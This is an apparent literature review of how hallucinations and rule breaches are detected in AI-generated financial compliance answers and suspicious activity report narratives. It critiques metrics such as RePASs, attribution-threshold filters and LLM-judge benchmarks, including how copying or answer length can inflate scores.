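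The experts' perfect coverage is also somewhat suspect. They supplied both the answers and the list of relevant obligations, so the two naturally match. When software applies the score, it counts every obligation in the retrieved passages, even those unrelated to the question. GPT-4's 0.22 and the experts' 1.00 therefore don't measure quite the same thing, although GPT-4 probably did leave out a lot.

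### Copying the rules beats answering the question

The competition, a shared task at a workshop in early 2025, ranked answers by RePASs. *MST-R* (Malviya, Dhingra and Singh, 2024) describes the entry of a team that came top of the leaderboard. The team tried three ways to produce an answer from the same retrieved passages. They had Llama 3.1 8B write it, pasted the passages together unchanged, and pasted them together without full stops, so that the whole answer became one long sentence.

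| Answer | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.215 | 0.091 | 0.129 | 0.41 |
| Passages pasted into one sentence | 0.715 | 0.098 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| Passages pasted unchanged | 0.986 | 0.076 | 0.932 | 0.947 |

The pasted passages scored higher than the experts' answers, whichever version of the experts' score is used. Even the unreadable single sentence came close to the lower of the experts' two scores. A second team also reached 0.947 by copying only the sentences that RePASs' own classifier labelled as obligations.

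Malviya and colleagues show that pasted passages reach the maximum score on any test data if every sentence entails itself and no two rules contradict each other, because the passages then have an entailment score of 1, a contradiction score of 0 and a coverage of 1. In practice, the passages' contradiction score was 0.076 because the entailment model labelled some pairs of genuine rules as contradictions. Malviya and colleagues examined three of these pairs and judged that all three should have been labelled neutral.

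An answer that merges or splits rules scores lower than one that copies them from the source. A good answer often merges two rules into one sentence, such as "You must verify the client's identity and keep a record for six years". That sentence entails both obligations, so its coverage is fine, but no single source sentence entails it, so its support score drops. If the writer instead explains one long rule in two short sentences, the source supports each one, but neither entails the whole rule, so coverage drops.

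Comparing longer blocks of text would help somewhat. When Malviya and colleagues compared blocks of four sentences instead of single sentences, Llama's entailment score rose from 0.215 to 0.362 and its contradiction score fell from 0.091 to 0.029. The answers were the same, so a large part of the original result depended on how the software split the text. Pasted passages would still score highest, though, because RePASs doesn't use the question. It gives a page of rules the same score whether or not the user asked about those rules.

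An LLM judge (a language model prompted to rate answers) reversed the order, giving Llama's answers an average of 3.91 and the pasted passages 2.82. The criteria were relevance, directness, detail and whether the answer dealt with all the concerns in the question. The method needs only the question and the answer, so a high rating is no evidence that Llama got the rules right.

A score of 0.947 is reasonable as a measure of hallucination, because text copied from the rulebook contains no invented rules. A compliance officer might also prefer an exact quotation to a fluent paraphrase. But optimizing a support score as if it measured quality causes problems. A firm that picks its model or prompt by RePASs will tend to choose one that produces long extracts, which its staff could have found by searching the rulebook.

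A score also stops being a reliable check once answers have been optimized for it. The second team then generated several answers to each question, kept the one with the best RePASs and revised it to remove contradictions and cover more obligations. This may well improve the answers. But if the entailment model wrongly accepts a certain kind of error, choosing among drafts favours those that contain it, and rescoring the chosen draft with the same model won't reveal the error. A firm that rewrites answers until they pass needs a different detector, or a person, to estimate how many errors remain.

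### Answers written without the rules

Copying is an extreme case that a reader would notice at once. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a less obvious failure. They had two small models answer ObliQA questions with and without the retrieved passages, then scored all the answers against those passages. They also gave the questions and passages to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length.

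| Model that wrote the answers | Saw the passages | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Teuken-7B | No | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B | Yes | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0.877 | 0.735 |

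Giving Qwen and Teuken the rules raised each model's total score by only 0.011. But when Deußer and colleagues read the answers generated without the rules, they found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing.

Such answers score well because they are vague. Almost any set of financial rules supports a sentence like "Firms must maintain adequate systems and controls", and the sentence contains no deadline or threshold that a rule could contradict. When Qwen was given the passages, its contradiction score more than doubled, presumably because its answers began to include specific statements. This increase cancelled most of the gain in coverage.

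Coverage was the only part of the score that clearly separated answers written with the passages from answers written without them, but it is a poor way to tell whether a given model used the rules. Teuken covered 25% of the obligations without the passages, while Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, covered only 17% with them. The tests without passages were also fairly small, with 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken.

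DeepSeek's model had the highest total in the study for a different reason. It listed nearly everything in the passages and so covered 88% of the obligations, but it had the lowest entailment score and the highest contradiction score of any model tested on ObliQA. A compliance department can't tell from the total whether it is getting thorough answers with doubtful sentences or cautious answers with gaps. Deußer and colleagues recommend against ranking systems by RePASs alone and suggest always reporting the results of a test without passages alongside it.

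Scores from different papers can't be compared either. Malviya and colleagues report an entailment score of 0.215 for Llama 3.1 8B, while Deußer and colleagues report 0.894 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. Both used the same formula and the same kind of questions. The specific questions and retrieved passages differ, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain a fourfold gap. A vendor's RePASs of 0.7 therefore means very little without the score of a simple baseline computed with the same software.

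Contradiction scores were even worse on Australian court judgments, where they ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. Judgments set out arguments that the court rejects, and a correct summary of the ruling contradicts those arguments. Firms that check answers against tribunal decisions or enforcement notices could get similar false alarms.

### Obligations that the search never found

Coverage counts only obligations in the retrieved passages. If the search misses a rule, that rule is missing from both the answer and the list used to check it. An answer can then have 100% coverage and still leave out an essential duty.

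Searches often miss the relevant passage. Deußer and colleagues trained a search model on ADGM's rules and combined it with keyword search. The combined system put the right passage among the first ten results 77% of the time, compared with 26% for an untrained LegalBERT. Even the combined system missed the passage in almost a quarter of cases, and comparing the answer with the retrieved text could not have revealed this.

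Filtering the search results can also distort the measure of completeness. Both Gokhan and colleagues and Deußer and colleagues discard passages with low relevance scores before the model writes its answer. This is sensible because, as Deußer and colleagues point out, weakly relevant passages add obligations that the answer then has to cover. But removing a relevant passage by mistake also shortens the list of obligations, so a stricter filter can make an answer look more complete when it actually leaves more out.

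Checking completeness properly requires a list of the governing rules that doesn't depend on the search. For a question that staff ask every week, a firm could have an expert write the list once and run the coverage check against it. For a new question, somebody has to work out which rules apply, which is most of the work of answering it.

### The newer datasets

The organisers responded to part of this in November 2025. Gokhan and Briscoe (2025), in *Grounded Answers from Multi-Passage Regulations*, built a dataset, ObliQA-MP, in which every question needs at least two passages. They began with 13,191 questions and had GPT-4.1 check whether each linked passage helped to answer its question. It labelled 20% of the 31,037 passages irrelevant, although all of them had passed the entailment filter. It found a direct answer in only 14% of the passages.

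The original filter used the passage as the premise and the question as the hypothesis. A question can't be true or false, so the entailment model was probably responding to shared vocabulary. One question is about how a fund manager can confirm that a certain kind of fund complies with its constitution. One of the two passages linked to it is a general requirement for financial institutions to set up compliance procedures, and GPT-4.1 classed that passage as related context. After the new check, 2,976 questions remained.

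The metric stayed the same, however. Gokhan and Briscoe's best system, which used GPT-4.1 mini to write its answers, scored 0.509 on RePASs. A system with a simpler search scored 0.485, although it covered 23% of the obligations and the best system covered about 20%. The best system scored higher because its sentences had better support.

The prompt may partly explain the low coverage. Gokhan and Briscoe told the model to leave out obligations outside the scope of the question, even if they appeared in the passages. This is a good instruction for a compliance assistant, but RePASs counts each of those obligations as missed.

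One of their sample answers also contains an error in an otherwise well-supported sentence. The source says that the regulator "expects" a firm's powers to include the ability to sanction its members, but the answer says that the firm "must" have this ability. The prompt had told the model to preserve such distinctions, which can matter in an enforcement case. An entailment model could easily accept the change.

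Gokhan and Briscoe say they didn't check whether the linked passages contain everything needed for a full answer, and they list better metrics as future work. Two datasets from 2026 come closer. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) reports a human audit of whether the set of governing rules for each question was complete. The easiest questions needed 1.3 rules on average and the hardest 6.1, often from different documents. No question had a missing rule that at least two annotators agreed on, which is encouraging, though a gap that only one annotator noticed wouldn't count.

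*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) is a test on the EU's AI Act with 110 questions, each with a list of correctness criteria and of articles that the answer should cite. These lists make omissions visible without giving credit for copying irrelevant rules. But experts have to write the criteria, which go out of date when the law changes. The test reflects the law as of 1 May 2026, and amendments with new deadlines and prohibitions came into force on 27 July.

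### Supported, complete and still unlawful

Even with a perfect list of obligations, a firm couldn't tell from the list alone whether it may give the answer. For example, a bank breaks the law if it tells a customer about a suspicious activity report, even if what it says is true. Detecting this takes a different kind of test, in which the hypothesis is "this breaks a rule" rather than "the source supports this".

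In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a detector at Alibaba Cloud. They used a language model to extract prohibited behaviour from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and financial experts sorted the results into 35 types of breach, from money laundering to misuse of client data. Language models then generated questions that invite a breach, harmless variants of those questions, and responses. FinGuard, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on this material, receives the definitions of the breaches, the question and the response, but no source, so it can't check whether a source supports a claim.

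In one of their test cases, a user asks whether a non-public interface could pull clients' credit records for model training and bypass the normal approval process. The response says that if such an interface exists, the purpose "can indeed be achieved". That sentence answers the question, and a technical manual might fully support it. The experts labelled the response a breach because it endorses misuse of client data. FinGuard flagged it, but Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B did not.

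Three experts labelled 1,020 pairs of questions and responses. They found a breach in 73% of the questions and 31% of the responses. The first row of the table is calculated from these shares.

| Detector | F1 on questions | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 84.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict setting) | 35.5% | 73.5% |
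| FinGuard | 90.2% | 85.4% |

On questions, FinGuard is the only detector in the table that does better than flagging everything. It also has a clear lead on responses, which matter more to a firm that wants to check what its assistant writes. But Dou and colleagues trained it on hundreds of thousands of examples from the same process that produced the test, while the general models had only a prompt. Some of the responses also came from models whose safety training had been removed, so 31% is not an estimate of how often a bank's assistant would break the rules.

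In ordinary use, breaches should be much rarer. Dou and colleagues report only F1 for the responses, but if precision and recall were both 85.4%, the false positive rate would be about 6.5%. At that rate, if one response in a hundred contained a breach, only about 12% of FinGuard's flags would be correct.

About 11% of the responses to acceptable questions contained a breach, so a filter that screens only users' questions would miss these breaches.

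FinGuard also has to learn each firm's own policies. Dou and colleagues took ten policy documents from sources FinGuard hadn't seen, and experts wrote 100 questions that would violate them. FinGuard's F1 was 68.4%, rising to 93.6% after further training on questions that the model generated from the documents. Every test question was a violation, so false alarms were impossible, and these scores correspond to catching 52 and 88 of the 100. It is unknown how many acceptable questions the retrained version would block.

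## How are drafted suspicious activity reports checked against the case evidence?

A suspicious activity report (SAR) has fields for names, dates and amounts, and a narrative in which the bank explains what it suspects and why. Language models can now draft the narrative. A detector can compare an answer about regulation with a rulebook, but it usually has to check a SAR narrative against transactions, alerts and customer records, which often contain no passage resembling the sentence being checked.

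### What the narrative must contain

According to the manual for US bank examiners from the FFIEC, an interagency council, the report's narrative should explain who did what, when and where, how it worked, and why it seems suspicious. It should describe the suspect's occupation or business and trace the money from its origin to its destination. Where possible, it should give the date and amount of each transaction instead of only a total. To explain why the activity seems suspicious, the bank has to say what makes it unusual for this customer and how it differs from the normal activity of similar customers.

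Older guidance from FinCEN (2003), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, also suggests including relationships between the parties and any incriminating statements by the suspect. Under FinCEN's current instructions, a bank corrects a filed report by completing the whole report again and noting the corrections at the start of the narrative.

### Why transactions are a difficult source

One of FinCEN's sample narratives is about a small used car business. In June 2003, its two signatories made six cash deposits of $9,800 each in ten days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the bank suspected them of splitting the money to avoid a report. Checking the narrative's claims requires very different kinds of evidence.

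| Claim in the narrative | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Each deposit was $9,800 | Six entries in the account's ledger |
| John Doe made the deposits on 3, 9 and 11 June | Branch records that link each deposit to a person |
| Nothing similar had happened since the account opened | Every transaction since September 2002 |
| The deposits appear designed to avoid a report | No single record, since this is an inference from the pattern |

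Retrieving a few relevant transactions is enough to check the first claim but not the third, because a transaction the search missed could contradict it. An entailment model given only the six June deposits should label the third claim neutral, even if it is true. Software can check the third claim by searching the whole ledger once someone has defined "similar".

Reports written by people contain errors too. FinCEN took most of its sample reports from real filings, removed identifying details and published the good ones as models to follow. Three of the four good examples from banks contradict themselves. In one, the deposits to a grocery store's account range from $4,446 to $9,729, yet 22 of them are described as being between $9,150 and $9,980. In the other two, an account number changes from one paragraph to the next. Removing the identifying details may have introduced some of these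 errors. A program that compares the figures within a narrative could catch all three contradictions without access to bank records, but it would need the records to determine which version is right.

### Drafting with a validation agent

In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first gave raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent for simple cases. When a case had several suspects, overlapping types of crime and a long transaction history, the models invented interactions and transactions, despite instructions not to add information. Checking and correcting the drafts used up all the time the models had saved.

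Their own system divides the work among several programs, which they call agents. Software first turns the transactions and customer records into structured summaries and masks sensitive details. A classifier then suggests which crimes the case may involve, and specialised agents look for signs such as unusually fast payments or transfers to risky countries. A language model writes the draft from these findings.

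A validation agent compares the draft's amounts, dates, places and identities with the structured data and with the other agents' findings. It uses rules to find mismatches and omissions, and a language model to judge whether the text is coherent. It passes any problems to an investigator, who edits the draft. Naik and colleagues avoided a design in which the investigator only has to click "approve".

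The validation agent uses much of the same material as the writer. If the first step misreads a transfer of $4,000 as $40,000, the draft will match the structured data and the check will pass. Catching this error requires checking the amount against the original ledger.

Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues convert these ratings to percentages and conclude that the drafts are 70% complete and save around 61% of investigators' time. But the 61% is only 3.06 divided by 5. By the same calculation, the lowest possible rating of 1 would count as a 20% saving. A rating of 3.06 is close to the middle of the scale, so it suggests a modest benefit. The paper doesn't report how many claims in the drafts were unsupported, or the validation agent's recall or false positive rate.

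### Is an attribution score evidence?

Some systems tie each sentence to the model that raised the alert. They use SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs, called features:

log-odds = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the model's estimated probability of fraud. Each φ is the contribution of one feature. In an invented example, the baseline is −3.0, or a probability of 5%. Many transfers to new payees add 2.1, a recently opened account adds 1.6, payments from someone the bank has already reported add 1.3, and a regular salary subtracts 0.4. The total is 1.6, or a probability of 83%.

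*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC. It looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The alert model has 280 features. For each alert, a language model receives the ten that contributed most, with their values and directions, and explains the alert to an analyst. The language model is instructed to cite only these features and to name the ones behind each warning sign.

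*Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (Uddin, May 2026) describes a design in which GPT-4o writes the narrative of the suspicious activity report (SAR), but a sentence is allowed only if a score that meets a set threshold supports it. A sentence about a transaction needs a SHAP value in the top 30%. A sentence about a relationship between two banks needs a score of at least 0.05 for how often a SAR from one follows a SAR from the other. A sentence about timing needs an attention weight (the share of the model's attention given to one time step) above 0.063.

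These scores are evidence about the model, and only indirectly about the customer. In the example above, the new account contributed 1.6, but opening an account is not suspicious conduct. The contribution of 1.3 depends on the bank's earlier report about somebody else. OCBC's features include the customer's age and the number of connected customers who appear in suspicious transaction reports. A large contribution from either feature supports the claim that the model raised the score because of it, but a claim about what the customer did needs support from the transactions themselves. The contribution can be just as large if the bank's data contain a wrong amount.

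A threshold can also exclude true and important statements. Suppose a customer tells a cashier he is moving money for a stranger. Under FinCEN's guidance, the bank should include this in the report, but if the alert model has no feature for conversations, no attribution score can support the sentence.

The evidence behind the relationship scores in Uddin's test is even weaker. Data on which banks file related reports are not public, so Uddin averaged the two banks' overall reporting rates and added a little random noise. Two banks could therefore exceed the threshold without ever reporting a related case. Uddin's later audit found that, after a software defect was corrected, this feature gave no detectable advantage in finding fraud.

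Uddin reports that 60% of the assertions are traceable to a score above the threshold, which is the mean of 30% for transactions, 50% for relationships and 100% for timing. The thresholds largely determine these numbers, since a cutoff that keeps the top 30% of values will keep 30% of them. Uddin acknowledges that the 100% is almost guaranteed. With the four time steps the paper describes, it is certain, because four weights that add up to 1 must include one of at least 0.25. If the system really removed every sentence without a sufficient score, the rate in the finished reports would be 100% for all three types.

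The accuracy figure is more useful. Only 57.7% of the amounts, dates and institution names in the generated reports matched the synthetic data, and 58.7% of the reports contained all five required fields. A filter that requires attribution scores evidently does not keep wrong facts out.

### Retrieval and counterfactual checks

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, April 2026) tests a different design on an earlier stage of the work, when a bank decides whether to dismiss an alert, keep monitoring or escalate it to an investigator. The system gives a language model a bundle of policies, customer details, transactions and similar past cases, each with an identifier. The model must cite at least one item in every paragraph and list any evidence that is missing or contradicts its recommendation. Software then checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates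 in the text match them. If it finds a mistake, it sends the model a description of the error and prompts it to write a new version.

The system also runs counterfactual checks, which change the facts of a case to see whether the answer changes. Suppose the model recommends escalation and gives nine cash deposits just below $10,000 as its reason. The system removes the deposits and runs the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the deposits probably weren't the real reason. In another version, the system removes a document that the model cited. The model should then stop citing it and adjust its explanation.

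| Measure | Model without retrieval | With retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical inconsistencies | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Invented policy | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contains their names and figures | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Appropriate change after evidence is removed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| F1 for escalation | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

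All the data were synthetic. The main dataset has 20,000 alerts generated by a statistical model fitted to the records of Spar Nord, a Danish bank. Torres and colleagues added cases from a simulator and wrote the policy documents. They reserved the latest 20% of alerts for testing, which would be 4,000 in the main dataset. They don't give the exact number or name the language models. Automatic comparisons determined what counted as an error, without expert review. It is unclear whether the error rates are shares of alerts or of individual claims.

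The model without retrieval was not given the policy documents, so its citations could match them only by chance. The drop in invented policy from 0.14 to 0.05 therefore mostly shows that a model cites policies more accurately when it has them. The later drop to 0.02 is harder to explain, since a counterfactual check tests whether a stated reason affects the decision, not whether the reason is true. This second drop may occur because rerunning the model gives it more chances to correct its mistakes.

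The numerical results may look too good because the software has already rejected drafts using comparisons that may resemble those used to calculate the error rate. The same problem can occur with answers revised to raise their RePASs.

Even with the full method, 12% of sentences mention names or figures that are missing from the evidence they cite. The other 88% can still be wrong, since a sentence that reverses the direction of a payment would pass this test. Torres and colleagues also define a rate for sentences that introduce facts absent from all the cited evidence. This measure is the closest to hallucination as defined here, but they report no result for it.

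### An alert that rests on zero payments

Software that fills in templates, without a language model, can also make errors of this kind. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) presents a system that monitors instant euro payments and drafts parts of SARs from counterfactuals. Some counterfactuals identify particular payments, as in "removing these two payments moves the score below threshold". Others identify only a summary indicator, such as the number of new payees in a week. The software used one template for both, so for the second kind it wrote "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", followed by a colon and an empty list.

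Abolfadl describes this as claiming transactional evidence that did not exist. The paper doesn't test any detectors on the sentence, but their probable results can be worked out.

| Check | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number with the record | Pass | The list of related payments does contain zero items |
| Check that every cited item exists | Pass | The sentence cites nothing, so no citation can fail |
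| Require a citation in every paragraph | Flag, if the sentence stands alone | There is no citation |
| Entailment model | Uncertain | The zero matches the record, but the record does not say that the alert rests on payments |
| Attribution threshold | Pass, if software links the sentence to the indicator | The indicator probably made a large contribution to the score |
| Remove the cited evidence and run again | Cannot run | There is no cited payment to remove |
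| Require dates and amounts | Flag | The sentence has none |

The number is correct, but the sentence wrongly implies that payments support the alert. Checks that compare figures and citations with the record are poorly suited to finding this error, but a simple rule that rejects empty lists would always catch it. An attentive investigator would also notice the zero. A language model given the same empty list might have written "The alert rests on several related payments". Software would catch that more easily because the count is wrong, but a person would find it much harder to notice.

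Abolfadl fixed the problem by giving each type of counterfactual its own wording. The text for an indicator now includes a warning that it refers to no identified transaction and "does not on its own identify conduct to report". The same warning would suit most sentences based on attribution scores, which can help an investigator decide where to look but can't replace the transactions.

KONTOGRAPH also saves each explanation with the version of the model that produced it. This matters because the score an explanation describes can change with the model version. When Abolfadl converted the alert model to another file format, the average score barely moved, but the number of alerts rose by 12%. If a bank recalculated a score during a later review, a sentence that was correct when written might no longer match it.

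### Which systems have been tested on real cases?

KONTOGRAPH has processed about 1.6 million payments, all simulated. Torres and colleagues also used only synthetic cases. Uddin tried the fraud model on real enforcement records, but measured the accuracy of the generated reports only on synthetic data. Naik and colleagues used real case data in their early trials of direct prompting. They also describe a live deployment of Co-Investigator AI, but the results they publish for it are the investigators' ratings.

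OCBC's system runs on real customers' accounts. Zhang and colleagues report that analysts confirmed money mules in 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That is about 269 confirmed cases a month, up from about 129. Analysts also said the written explanations made alerts easier to work through.

The 89% measures how well the bank selects accounts, not whether the explanations are accurate. An inaccurate explanation could raise the rate, because analysts see the explanation before deciding whether to confirm an alert, and a persuasive one with a wrong fact could lead them to confirm a case they would otherwise have dismissed. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review that covers Co-Investigator AI and similar tools, calls for evaluations of how faithful the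 text is to the evidence and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

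## Do large language models make better judges, and which errors do they miss?

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a source supports a text. Judges usually do better than small entailment models not trained on the task, and they can also handle longer documents and explain their verdicts. But their published scores are often misleading. In a leading financial benchmark, a program could find about three quarters of the hallucinations just by counting words, and in one recent test, the best judge's prompt included the correct answer.

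### How a judge works

The prompt usually contains the source, the text to check, a definition of hallucination and a format for the reply. At BNY, Pawar and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to judge summaries of financial texts. Their prompt adds a list of key facts from the source and defines ten types of error, including flipped negations, invented causes and dropped qualifiers. For each claim, GPT-4.1 returns a yes-or-no verdict, a severity rating and an explanation, in a format that software can read.

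One approach counts a summary as hallucinated if either of two separate verdicts flags it. If each verdict had 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and their errors were independent, the combination would have 96% recall and a 19% false positive rate. Two runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increases in both rates are probably smaller.

An LLM judge, unlike an entailment model, can write out intermediate steps before its verdict, which helps if a claim depends on both a rule on page 3 and a definition on page 40. Its prompt can also hold a long filing.

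A large language model judge takes far more computing power than an entailment model. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ran a DeBERTa entailment model on an Apple M4 Pro, a chip for laptops and small desktop computers. Its main judge, Qwen3-235B, has 235 billion parameters and ran on a server. A firm with many documents may want to use a judge only on claims flagged by a check that needs less computing power.

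Language-model judges are also less repeatable than entailment models. An entailment model gives the same two texts the same scores every time, but a language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so its verdict can change from one run to the next. The verdict can also change with the wording of the prompt. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find market manipulation in artificial trading records. Rewording the prompt and reordering its sections, without changing the records, lowered Claude Fable 5.1's F1 from 70% to 62%. A different rewording raised it by about two points.

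A firm therefore has to test the exact prompt and model version it plans to use. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating judges of high-risk financial text against human-rated examples, with periodic expert checks.

### How many false alarms do judges raise?

The clearest figures come from *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o to write conversations between a customer and an assistant, based on real Korean financial documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then inserted errors, mostly by changing a few words, and people reviewed the results. Half of the 808 test conversations end in a hallucination. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

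| Judge | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 88% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o caught the same share of hallucinations, but GPT-4o raised about three times as many false alarms. GPT-4o also flagged a lot of correct text in the American Express study. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly everything, so its 96% recall is weak evidence that it can tell hallucinations from correct text.

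Larger Qwen3 models were better at spotting changed numbers and modifiers, but the 32-billion-parameter version was hardly better than the smallest at spotting misused financial terms. Cho and colleagues conclude that catching these errors requires knowledge of finance. They studied Korean terms, so the finding may not carry over to other languages.

The judges also misclassified many refusals. An assistant should refuse to answer a question when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Commercial models such as GPT-5 were good at recognising unjustified refusals, but often labelled justified ones as errors. GPT-5 classified only 62.5% of all refusals correctly. A firm that adjusts its assistant to score well with such a judge could teach it to guess when it should refuse.

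The errors in the test also differ from those in ordinary use. Cho and colleagues examined a deployed financial chatbot, where experts confirmed 224 hallucinations. Of these, 73 were invented details, 65 were answers to questions that the retrieved passages could not answer, only 22 were wrong numbers, and one was a changed modifier. A judge that detects small edits well may therefore be detecting errors that seldom occur in practice.

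### PHANTOM and long filings

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for testing detectors on much longer sources. It uses four kinds of US securities filings: annual reports, reports of major events, mutual fund prospectuses and the proxy statements companies send to shareholders before a vote.

Ji and colleagues took passages of about 500 tokens and had Llama 3.3 70B write a faithful and a hallucinated answer to each question, according to *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026). Human experts checked a subset. The team then surrounded each passage with other text from real filings to make a source of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the passage at the beginning, middle or end. The judge receives the question, the source and one of the answers, and decides whether the source supports that answer.

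Detection got worse as the sources grew longer. Thrift (2026) summarises the scores of individual models in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1 on the short passages, 0.916, but it had also written the answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.882 in a version that reasons before answering and 0.848 in one that doesn't. Qwen2.5-7B did little better than guessing. But Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuning open models on PHANTOM helped.

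### Long answers are usually the false ones

Chen and colleagues then compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM without using any detector. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0.

| Answers | A quarter have at most | Median | A quarter have at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2 words | 25 words | 55 words |
| Hallucinated | 55 words | 67 words | 88 words |

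A program that flagged every answer of 55 words or more, without checking the filings, would catch about 75% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag about 25% of the faithful answers. It could also pass every answer under 28 words, which would clear more than half of the faithful answers and none of the hallucinated ones.

This makes the benefit of fine-tuning on PHANTOM hard to interpret, because a model could improve just by learning to flag long answers. In a compliance department, such a model would wrongly flag careful answers that include all the conditions and exceptions. Chen and colleagues don't test whether the judges relied on length.

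Word overlap is another cue. Chen and colleagues measured the share of each answer's three-word sequences that also appear in the source. The median was 0.55 for faithful answers and 0.34 for hallucinated ones. But many faithful answers were loose paraphrases, and at least a quarter of them had less overlap than most of the hallucinations. A detector that relied on overlap would wrongly flag these faithful answers.

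ReguSim's trading records contained a different cue, since some account names suggested the account's role in the manipulation. When Luo and colleagues replaced these with neutral names, F1 fell by 8 to 18 percentage points for all four language models they tested, and the best model scored 71% after the change. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 89% on the same records after training on 900 labelled examples. A small trained model can therefore outperform a large language model on a narrow task with structured data.

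### Which errors did the judge miss?

PHANTOM contains few kinds of error, and it classes 81.3% of its hallucinations as misrepresentations of the source. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model write new false answers to 454 of PHANTOM's questions, aiming for nine types of error. A separate check confirmed 3,654 of the answers as hallucinations. Chen and colleagues then gave the answers to an LLM judge, which their paper doesn't name.

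| Intended error | Confirmed hallucinations | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| No particular type, in PHANTOM's original style | 301 | 46.8% |
| Reasoning error | 400 | 38.2% |
| Instruction drift (straying from the instructions) | 396 | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 23.6% |
| Wrong entity | 357 | 17.6% |
| Wrong date or period | 441 | 11.1% |
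| Wrong number | 400 | 6.8% |
| Regulatory error, such as an invented requirement | 452 | 5.3% |

The low miss rate for regulatory errors is good news for compliance teams, but the miss rate for unsupported inferences is more worrying. A judge that misses these inferences could easily pass a SAR that states a customer's intention as fact.

These rates are only a rough guide, because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. In one, the judge has 100% accuracy on errors of date or period, but in the other it missed 11.1% of them. For instruction drift, the first table gives an accuracy of 88.6% and the second a miss rate of 28.5%.

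Surprisingly, the judge was more likely to miss answers that differed greatly from the correct one, such as complete rewrites, than answers with a small change, such as a swapped number. This held for seven of the nine types, and Chen and colleagues don't explain it. Some rewrites may have been mislabelled, since another part of the filing can support an answer that differs from the reference.

The judge missed between 19% and 24% of the hallucinations whether the source was short or long, which conflicts with the decline that Ji and colleagues found for longer sources. Length may not have mattered because the judge was given the correct answer and didn't need to search the filing. The improved version was given the answer, but the paper doesn't specify what the original version received.

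### What does 95.6% accuracy mean?

The original judge was 80.2% accurate, which is worse than labeling every answer a hallucination. Of the 4,085 usable answers in the test, 3,654 were hallucinations and only 431 were faithful, so flagging everything would have been correct 89.4% of the time.

The judge was still more useful than this comparison suggests. The miss rates in the table imply that it caught about 78% of the hallucinated answers. Combined with its accuracy, they also imply that it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the faithful ones.

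Chen and colleagues then rewrote the prompt so that the judge first decides whether the answer is a hallucination and then picks a type. Accuracy rose to 95.6%. However, they describe the judge as comparing the answer with "the question, source context, and correct answer". A compliance officer who already had the correct answer would not need to ask a model the question. The 95.6% therefore measures how well a model can compare an answer with a known solution. This is useful for testing an assistant before launch, but it provides little evidence of how well the judge would check new answers against a rulebook.

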